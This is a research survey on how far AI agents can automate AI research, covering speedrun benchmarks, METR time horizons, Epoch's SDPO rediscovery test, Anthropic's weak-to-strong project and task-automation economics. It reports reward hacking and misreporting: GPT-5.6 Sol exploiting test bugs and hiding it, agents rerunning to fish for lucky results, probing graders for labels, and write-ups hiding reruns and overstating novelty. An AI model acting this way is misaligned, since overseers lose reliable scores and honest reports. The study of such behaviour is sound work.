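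Almost all the models had similar ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully. Weaker models gave up on a whole approach after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the code had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, which a simple keep-or-discard loop would never find.

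Agents closed most of the gap in Prime Intellect's test and achieved almost nothing in METR's, partly because Prime Intellect tested newer models. But METR's agents also had to improve on some of the best code that people had written, while Prime Intellect's started 690 steps behind a result that people had already achieved. Catching up to a known result is easier than improving on the best one, particularly for a model trained on the literature. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the techniques that worked resembled published ones.

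Agents have occasionally got ahead of humans too. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that an agent using Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline. That took two agents about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours. By August, the best human claim was 2,600 steps.

### Reproducing papers and training small models

Other benchmarks cover research skills besides making training more efficient. The scores below come from Clark, and the latest is from April 2026. Newer models may well have scored higher.

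| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Run the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 past competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Post-train a small model to do better on a given test | – | 25–28% (April 2026); people: 51% |

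One of CORE-Bench's creators has declared it solved. The 95.5% score is for the hardest group of tasks, in which the agent has to install the software, get the code to run and find the right numbers in the output. This work is often tedious, so automating it is useful. But the agent receives the original code and data, so it doesn't have to work out from the paper what the researchers did. It also doesn't have to judge whether their conclusion was right.

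MLE-bench tests AI agents on old contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction programs. An agent's score is the share of contests in which its entry would have earned a medal. The best system in February was Google's Gemini 3 running inside a program that searched through many possible solutions.

Agents were furthest behind people on PostTrainBench. Each agent got a small model that had only been pretrained, such as SmolLM3, and had to prepare it for one test, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises. The human score comes from the finished versions that the models' developers released. The agents scored only about half as well, even though they could concentrate on a single test while the developers wanted a model that would be useful for many purposes. But the developers could probably use far more time and computing power.

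### How long a task can an agent complete?

Each benchmark has its own scale, so a score of 64% on one can't be compared directly with 28% on another. METR's time horizon puts many kinds of tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take people. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check almost all of the answers.

The method has three steps, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Next, it has an agent attempt each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is:

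P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are often several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

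The length of tasks that AI agents can complete, known as their time horizon, has grown rapidly. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude Mythos Preview followed in May with at least 16 hours. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven.

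METR's latest estimates are very imprecise because it is running out of hard tasks. To find where the curve crosses 50%, it needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so the result on one task can shift that group's success rate by 20 percentage points. For Opus 4.6, the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours from this set of tasks are unreliable.

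GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test software, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. Depending on how METR treats those attempts, its estimate of the model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, and METR doesn't consider either number reliable.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would multiply or divide all the horizons by 2.3.

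A steady doubling time needn't mean a steady rise in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the easier jump between the release of GPT-4 and that of the first reasoning models in 2024, so progress in that period may look faster on METR's chart than it was.

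METR published a new version of its tests on November 20, 2026, that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

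The gap that Naam pointed out between benchmarks and real work is large. The 46% success rate at OpenAI on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a time horizon of around three hours. Months earlier, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the models and the ways of judging success differ. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions, and their lengths are based on how long a newcomer would take. An employee who knows the code can do the same work faster, so a "four-hour task" inside a company may be harder than a four-hour task in METR's test.

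### What a score leaves out

An agent may improve its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. In Prime Intellect's early runs, some models exploited the statistical test by varying the number of training runs they submitted. The company then required eight runs with fixed random values and an average loss slightly below the official target, so that a submission would pass by luck alone only about once in a thousand attempts. In METR's speedrun test, the contest's maintainer considered only about 70% of the best models' changes fit to include. Someone has to design such checks and notice when they fail, which matters more as agents get better at finding loopholes.

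Results on small models also don't reliably predict results on large ones, as the trials of Muon's weight decay showed. Gundlach and colleagues, cited in METR's April analysis, found that the biggest efficiency gains came from ideas whose benefits increase with scale. An agent that keeps only what helps within five minutes could discard those ideas. Karpathy's 20 improvements did carry over to a model twice as deep, but a model that trains in under two hours is still tiny. METR points out that a leading lab may need to spend millions of dollars on computing power to find out whether a new pretraining method works.

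Most importantly, much of AI research has no score to improve. METR says its own measure works only when someone has already turned the goal into a number. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is a normal part of its staff's work, and the staff found none of the designs useful.

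## Can AI systems come up with new research and carry it through?

An agent can speed up a training program because someone has already decided what to measure. A whole research project also involves finding an idea, designing a fair test, interpreting the results and deciding when to give up. AI agents have completed such projects with impressive results when the problem had a clear score and experiments were cheap. On other projects, they dropped promising ideas too early or presented failures as successes. People still come up with most of the main ideas behind new models.

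### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval to find out whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people invented. This is hard to test because models are trained on so much of the literature that they may have memorized the answer. To prevent this, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, picked a recent paper that wasn't in the models' training data and cut the agents off from the internet.

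The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program gets one score for the whole attempt, which doesn't show where it went wrong. SDPO shows the model its attempt again with feedback, such as the error message. With this hint, the model predicts some of the tokens differently. Training then moves the model towards those better predictions, token by token, so that it learns to make them without the hint.

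GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of running time on one AI chip), or about 16 days on eight chips, to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. They had to do everything from the first idea to the final analysis. Owen and Bye then calculated how much of SDPO's gain each agent achieved. For example, if SDPO raised a test result from 50% to 60%, a method that reached 55% would have achieved half of the gain.

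GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a method that, on a generous reading, achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

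Both agents still wrote up their work as a success. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a high score by luck more likely. If results vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

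Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result carefully, which uses up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

The test is demanding, because SDPO is a published success and human researchers also try many ideas that never become papers. A typical research team with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. The result shows that agents can't yet reliably produce work of that standard, but not how far they are behind an ordinary team.

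### When the agent already knows the idea

Before Owen and Bye had finished, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. This made it possible to test what happens when an agent doesn't have to think of the idea.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative results. The change it then presented as its main innovation added little to its score. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

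So a lack of ideas can't be the only reason for the low scores. A bug can make a good method look useless, as it did for some agents in the NanoGPT speedrun. Fable 5.1 apparently had information about a paper in which the method worked, which was an unusually good reason to suspect a bug in its code.

The follow-up doesn't completely separate ideas from execution, though. The task called for a novel method, so a model that recognised SDPO had reason to change or avoid it. Asking the agents to reproduce the paper's result would be a better test of execution alone.

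### Supervising a stronger model

An Anthropic project from April 2026 had a much better outcome. It dealt with an AI safety problem, which is that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the advanced AI. The small model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and the larger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to do as well as if the labels had all been correct.

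Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the small model's score, C is the larger model's score after training on correct labels, and S is the larger model's score after training on the small model's labels. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that gets the larger model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

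In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The small model had half a billion parameters and the larger one 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings on a forum and exchanging code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

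The agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. One method kept the half of the training data whose labels best fitted the way the larger model already grouped similar examples, and this alone reached 0.75.

People had chosen the problem, the data and the scoring method. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction to start from. These directions can't have taken long to write, but in a comparison run without them, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score.

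The agents also had advantages that make their score of 0.97 hard to compare directly with the researchers' 0.23. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also have their answers scored as often as they liked, so they could tailor their methods to the test.

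Some agents went further and trained models from many random starting points, keeping whichever happened to score best, or changed a single answer to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. On a programming version of the task, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they no longer needed the small model's labels. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and they recommend testing agents' methods on completely new data.

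Their own checks of this kind gave mixed results. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked only on mathematics. The researchers then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, which could easily have been due to chance. They suspect they drew out the large model's own judgments poorly, and they tried only one way of doing so.

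Anthropic later had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception. The best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. That is better evidence of transfer, although the larger model had only 9 billion parameters.

### Why the two studies came out so differently

Better models can't explain Anthropic's better result, because Opus 4.6 is older than both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks differed in several ways that helped Anthropic's agents:

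| | InnovationEval | Weak-to-strong project |
|---|---|---|
| Method to beat | A strong existing method | Older methods that recovered at most 23% of the gap |
| Point of comparison | A successful published paper | A week of tuning by two researchers |
| Source of ideas | The agents | Broad directions from people, details from the agents |
| Gains from lucky runs | Excluded from the 15% figure | Possible, because the agents could submit answers without limit |

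The first two rows probably matter most. When Anthropic's agents started, three quarters of the gap was still open, and nobody had shown how much of it a determined human effort could close. The agents in InnovationEval started from a method that was already good and had to match an improvement that other researchers had thought worth publishing. In the NanoGPT speedrun, agents also gained much more when they started well behind the best human result.

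Anthropic's agents also had time for more failed attempts. Each training run took less than two hours, so they could test an idea, drop it and try another many times in five days. The looser scoring probably raised their result somewhat, but it's unlikely to explain most of the increase from 0.23 to 0.97, since the best method also worked on other kinds of problem.

### From an idea to a paper

Both studies gave the agents a number to improve. Many research projects start with a question and end with a paper that other researchers have to find convincing. The best-known attempt to automate that whole process is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024. In the first version, a language model proposed ideas based on some starting code, searched the literature for similar work, ran experiments and wrote a paper, which another model reviewed.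 Each paper cost about $15 to produce. The second version, from 2025, no longer needed starting code written by people and explored several variants of an experiment before choosing which to develop.

Sakana submitted three papers from the second version to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. One paper reported that a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways hadn't worked. It received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

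This was an achievement for a system that had produced the entire paper, but the standard was modest. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and Sakana judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. People had also picked those three from a larger set the system wrote.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

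The agents had more trouble pursuing ideas than coming up with them. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They had dropped their most ambitious aims by the end of the first day, and never fundamentally changed course after that. When an AI reviewer criticised their drafts, often for the same faults that the experts later found, the agents mostly added caveats. Both runs used less than half of the budget for model use.

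The original authors knew they were reading AI-written papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kapoor and a co-author, Arvind Narayanan, are known sceptics about rapid self-improvement in AI, though they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them to reduce the risk of bias. Still, the agent's mistake of giving up on a promising idea too soon is much the same one Fable 5.1 made when it dropped SDPO after a few bad experiments.

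### Do AI ideas hold up when people carry them out?

Agents' poor execution could be hiding good ideas. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University tested this by having people carry out the ideas instead. They began in 2024 by collecting research ideas from language-processing researchers and from a language model, and asking other experts to judge them without knowing the source. The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel on average.

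A 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from either a person or the AI. Each participant spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers judged the finished papers, scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

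An idea can seem original because nobody has yet found the reason it doesn't work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see how well each method performed and whether the experiments were thorough, which a proposal can't show. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI's ideas went to weaker researchers.

Research by AI systems has had two separate weaknesses. In the Stanford study, competent people carried out AI-generated ideas and found that many were worse than they had looked. In Epoch AI's follow-up, agents had an idea known to be good but couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had. The Stanford ideas came from a 2024 model, so current models may well have better ones. But the study is a good reason to distrust any claim about AI creativity that depends on experts reading proposals.

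### Choosing the next step

Research also involves many smaller decisions, such as which explanation for a failed run to check first. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these decisions, using records of its own researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models received the record up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher did.

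Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge may also have favoured proposals from models similar to itself.

The test includes only moments when the researcher's choice turned out badly, so these results don't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A model might do better on 6 of those 10 and worse on 15 of the other 90. It would be a worse guide overall but win 60% of the comparisons in this test. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, and treats the human choices as a fixed standard for tracking its models. Testing randomly chosen moments would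 show whether following Claude's advice throughout a project would help.

### Whose ideas went into GPT-6 Astra?

Experiments on chosen problems can't show what agents contribute to a leading lab's models. For its November report, OpenAI asked its researchers where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Their answers appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Researchers in post-training and safety said people had come up with all of the main ideas, though models had helped carry them out. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

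*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, supports the pretraining researchers' account. It mentions "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" in the most recent models, but attributes most of 2026's rapid progress in pretraining to long-term research and investment in computing power.

Pretraining may have come first because its goal of lowering the loss is unusually clear, so a researcher can judge an agent's suggestion by trying it. Post-training and safety researchers often have to decide what good behaviour is before they can measure it.

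Credit for ideas is hard to assign, however. If an agent lists thirty possible changes and a researcher recognises the one worth testing, both have contributed something essential. People may remember their own part better than the agent's and may forget the suggestions that led nowhere. The answers are useful mainly because the researchers knew the work firsthand. Even those most impressed by AI described it as a partner.

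### Is research taste a lasting human advantage?

Researchers at OpenAI also told the company that they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Nobody seriously disputes that people have this advantage today, but there is disagreement about whether it will last.

Training larger models on more data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Anthropic considers this unlikely, but says that progress might then depend on a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, the network design behind all current leading models. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found fit this view, since the agents had plenty of knowledge and budget but used them badly. A weakness in mid-2026 models isn't evidence of a permanent limit, though, and some of the faults, such as leaving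 half the budget unspent, look fixable.

The opposing view is that models will acquire taste in time, like other skills before it. Anthropic compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems also used to do badly. One pretraining researcher at OpenAI claimed to be better than AI at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would stay true for long.

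In an essay, OpenAI's chief scientist makes a similar argument from mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when an improved model suddenly began to produce major results. Simple insights in deep learning have also gone unnoticed for years, so the chief scientist thinks a comparable run of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. The analogy is imperfect, as the chief scientist partly concedes, because deep learning relies more on experiments. Testing a new pretraining method takes computing power, whereas a mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone.

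AI research might also come to depend less on taste. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Wen and colleagues suggest that a wide variety of ideas might replace taste if only results count. In their experiment, though, the agents explored widely only after people had given them different directions.

Whether variety can replace taste also depends on the price of a trial. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an agent's does. The researcher needs five trials on average to find a success, and the agent needs fifty. If a trial costs $100, the agent's 45 extra trials cost $4,500, which is less than a few weeks of a researcher's salary. If a trial costs $1 million, as it can when a lab tests a new method at large scale, the extra trials cost $45 million. Trials on small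 models are cheaper, but it takes taste to judge which of their results to trust at scale.

Research taste looks more like a skill that models are acquiring than a permanent human advantage, because their small research decisions seem to be improving and labs have begun using their suggestions in real models. There is much less evidence about large decisions, such as which problem a team should spend the next year on. A lab makes few of these decisions, and it may take most of that year to find out whether one was right.

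## Why are some research tasks automated before others?

Many people think AI takes over the research tasks that are easiest to check first. A crashed training run is obvious within minutes, but nobody can quickly check whether a lab spent the past year on the right problem, which may be why AI systems are slow to acquire research taste. Ease of checking is probably the best single explanation for the order of automation, but some tasks don't fit it, and there are several rival explanations.

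| Explanation | Which tasks should come first |
|---|---|
| Checking | Those where it is cheap to tell whether the work succeeded |
| Length | Those that a person finishes quickly |
| Training data | Those that resemble a lot of existing text and code |
| Local knowledge | Those that need nothing known only to the team |
| Cost of mistakes | Those where an error does little harm |
| Compute | Those where each attempt needs few chips |
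| Price | Those where an agent costs less than a person |

These explanations overlap a good deal, since a long task is often also hard to check and expensive to attempt. The informative cases are therefore those where the explanations lead to different predictions.

### Tasks that follow rules

Economists asked the same question about earlier computers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. One of their examples was monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. They classed driving through city traffic as not routine, because people can do it without being able to state the rules they follow. This point came from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

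"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argued that as computing got cheaper, firms would use computers for routine tasks and people would do more of the nonroutine ones. US data from 1960 to 1998 supported this. From the 1970s, routine work declined and analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in industries that were adopting computers quickly.

Autor and colleagues' theory fits the first wave of automation in AI research, when programs searched for good hyperparameters within fixed limits. It doesn't fit the order in which tasks are being automated now. They put complex communication and problem-solving among the tasks that computers couldn't do, but at OpenAI, agents now do much better at communication and analysis than at writing code for inference and serving.

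The theory fails here because nobody has to state the rules for a language model. The model learns from examples of people doing the task, so knowledge that people can't put into words is less of an obstacle where there are enough examples. In 2003 the three economists noted that software that learns from examples was under development, but it had played little part in computerization up to then.

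They also cite a point from the economist Herbert Simon that has held up better: a machine that can't cope with a messy workplace may do well in a controlled one. AI labs can control the environment too. Karpathy's autoresearch let the agent edit only one file, and the ZGCM-1 team gave its agents validated scripts and notes from earlier debugging. The order of automation therefore depends partly on which tasks people have prepared for agents.

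### Why cheap checking helps

Cheap checking helps first during training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. As an invented example, suppose a model needs 100,000 scored attempts to become good at a task. If a program can grade each attempt for one cent, the grading costs $1,000. If a researcher who earns $150 an hour needs an hour to grade each one, it costs $15 million.

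Even if grading is free, running the attempts costs money. If each one involves training a small model on eight chips for eight hours, at $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 attempts cost $12.8 million. Ease of checking, task length and compute requirements therefore partly overlap as explanations, because all three affect the cost of a scored attempt.

Checking also matters after training, when a user has to decide whether to accept the model's work. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to give Claude work that was self-contained, low-stakes or easy to verify. One praised it for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

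People can easily check some work that no program can grade. For example, a researcher who has just finished an experiment will quickly notice a wrong claim in a summary of it. This may partly explain why agents do well at communication. Another reason is probably that their models were trained on an enormous number of reports and summaries.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, that show how useful a good check is. In one, a team used agents to rebuild STAR, a genetics program with more than 20,000 lines of code, in another programming language. Using the old program as an answer key, the team ran both versions on 10,000 short stretches of yeast genetic code, and the results matched in more than 99.8% of cases. Across the eight projects, though, agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct,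 and much of the human effort moved from writing code to verifying it.

AI research has a similar divide. Agents have made large gains on problems with a clear score, but in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers rejected both papers that agents wrote on open questions. The low success rate for building training and evaluation environments, 29%, also fits the idea that tasks are automated sooner when their results are easy to check. An environment is itself a kind of check, and its flaws may stay hidden until a model finds a loophole.

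However, some of this pattern comes from how people measure progress. Epoch AI warned about "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Even if agents had improved as much at choosing research directions as at speeding up code, charts would show the faster code, while evidence of better research choices would be mostly anecdotal.

### Monitoring a run and launching one

The most useful evidence comes from tasks that are alike in most ways but have very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 35% of launches. Both involve the same machines and internal software, and neither is well documented in public for training runs as large as OpenAI's. Training data and local knowledge therefore don't explain the gap very well.

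The speed of feedback explains why some tasks are automated first better than the amount of computing power wasted by mistakes does. A crash shows up at once, while a wrong setting at launch can stay hidden for hours. Each failed launch also uses up computing power, but a problem that nobody notices during a run can waste as many chip-hours.

But the 79% may exaggerate how good agents are at monitoring. If only one monitoring session in four contained a real problem, an agent that did nothing and reported that all was well would be right 75% of the time. If OpenAI's judge counts sessions without a problem as successes, the success rate for sessions with a real problem could be much lower. An agent can't succeed at launching a run by doing nothing.

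### Research code and serving code

Agents also succeed more often at code for research infrastructure (43%) than at code for serving models to users (25%). Ease of checking doesn't explain this difference, because a program can test whether serving software gives the right answers and how fast it runs. Agents are also extremely good at speeding up code in isolated tests of that kind.

A company's production code belongs to a large system that many people depend on. Some faults appear only under real traffic, and a mistake can interrupt service for customers. Code for an experiment may run a few times before someone deletes it. One Anthropic employee said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude".

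When mistakes do more damage, the measured success rate can be lower even if agents are equally good at both kinds of code. An engineer worried about an outage will intervene sooner, and any intervention counts against the agent. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore reflect the engineers' caution.

The need for local knowledge probably delays automation too. Anthropic's staff complained of a "cold start problem", where they know a great deal about their team's code that Claude doesn't, and explaining it can take longer than doing the work themselves. Yet OpenAI's researchers report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal infrastructure, which isn't public knowledge either.

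The two reports are compatible if how soon a task is automated depends on whether someone has written down the knowledge it requires. An agent can read private code, manuals and error logs, but it can't find out why a strange setting is there if the reason is only in an engineer's memory. If so, a lab could automate some tasks sooner just by keeping better notes.

Evidence from outside the labs also fits this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding-agent sessions with Claude. When people knew more about the subject, Claude did more work per instruction and sessions succeeded more often. Experts can supply missing facts and notice mistakes, though they may also be better at choosing tasks that Claude can do.

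### Are long tasks harder because they are long?

A task's length affects AI's success rate, but the kind of work affects it more. At OpenAI, the October success rate was 11 percentage points lower for tasks of four to eight hours than for tasks of two to four hours. The gap in success rate between monitoring and serving code is 54 points, though serving tasks may be longer on average, so length could account for some of it.

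Comparing benchmarks with real work also suggests that length isn't the main difficulty. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give tasks 41 and 33 times as long. METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, and an expert can be up to ten times as fast, but correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark lengths three to four times too long. The rest of the gap probably arises because real work is messier and no program can grade it.

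Agents can also work for a very long time when someone has fixed the goal. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions an AI system that worked for 19 days without human intervention on a single task in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. Long tasks tend to be hard because they usually involve more decisions that nobody has specified, so a long task without such decisions may be fairly easy.

### When is an agent cheaper than a person?

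Even if an agent can do a task, a lab may have no reason to use it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, model an economy in which firms automate existing tasks while new tasks appear at which people have an advantage. In this kind of model, a task that machines are able to do passes to them once they do it more cheaply:

R / M < W / L

R is the cost of running the machine for an hour, and M is how much of the task it completes in that hour. W is the worker's hourly wage, and L is how much of the task the worker completes in an hour. A slow machine can therefore still replace a fast worker if it is cheap enough to run.

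This condition assumes that the machine's output is usable. Agents often fail, so a lab also has to pay for checking and for redoing the failures. Suppose an agent tries a task once, a person checks the result, and the person does the task from scratch if the agent has failed. Using the agent then saves money if:

a + c + (1 − p) × m × D < p × H

In this formula, a is the cost of the agent's attempt, c is the cost of checking it, p is the agent's chance of success and H is the cost of a person doing the task. The check misses a share m of the failures, and each missed failure does damage D before someone finds it and redoes the work. The right-hand side is the human labour that the agent saves on average. The table compares two tasks, using OpenAI's success rates and invented numbers for everything else.

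| | Monitoring a run | Writing serving code |
|---|---|---|
| Person does the task (H) | $600 | $600 |
| Agent's attempt (a) | $40 | $40 |
| Checking the result (c) | $30 | $225 |
| Chance of success (p) | 79% | 25% |
| Failures the check misses (m) | 10% | 10% |
| Damage from a missed failure (D) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Left side: attempt, checking and damage | $112 | $415 |
| Right side: human labour saved | $474 | $150 |
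| Average total cost with the agent | $238 | $865 |

The agent saves $362 on monitoring and loses $265 on serving code. Even if the agent's attempt were free, the serving task would cost $825, compared with $600 for a person working alone. To be worth using on that task, the agent would need a success rate above 58%, or above 34% if good automatic tests cut the cost of checking to $30.

The formula is too pessimistic in treating every failure as worthless. An engineer can often correct one mistake and keep the rest of the agent's work, so a lab might sensibly use agents for serving code even at a success rate of 25%.

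Price doesn't seem to have determined the order so far. The 19-day MirrorCode run cost $2,600, or about $137 a day, far less than a software engineer costs. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents per day in October at list prices. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, which is no longer a trivial expense, although OpenAI's actual cost may be well below list prices. Even so, a token costs the same whether the agent is watching a run or writing serving code. Tasks differ mainly in how many tokens they need, how often the agent fails and how much work it takes to detect the failures.

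### What researchers expected in 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about how AI would change their work over the following five years. All eight expected automation to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, while people continued to form hypotheses and analyse results. The table compares the ratings in Owen's report with the nearest categories in OpenAI's 2026 data.

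| Task in the interviews | Rating in 2024 | Agents' success rate at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Easier to automate | 79% |
| Writing prototype code | Easier | 43% (research infrastructure) |
| Organising large training runs | Unclear | 35% (launching runs) |
| Making systems fast and efficient | Unclear | 25% (inference and serving code) |
| Analysing results | Harder | 58% |
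| High-level planning | Harder | No rate: people decide |

The ratings have held up well, except for analysis. They even distinguish monitoring from launching, and prototypes from performance work. One reason Owen gives for the doubt about organising large runs is that many of the details aren't in the training data.

Analysis may be less of an exception than it looks. The researchers were thinking of hard cases, such as working out whether a result supports a hypothesis or why a system behaves as it does, while OpenAI's category also covers many smaller jobs. OpenAI's automatic judge may also have scored analysis too high.

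The prediction that coding would be automated first was right about what researchers at OpenAI first used agents for, but less accurate about which tasks agents would first be able to do without help.

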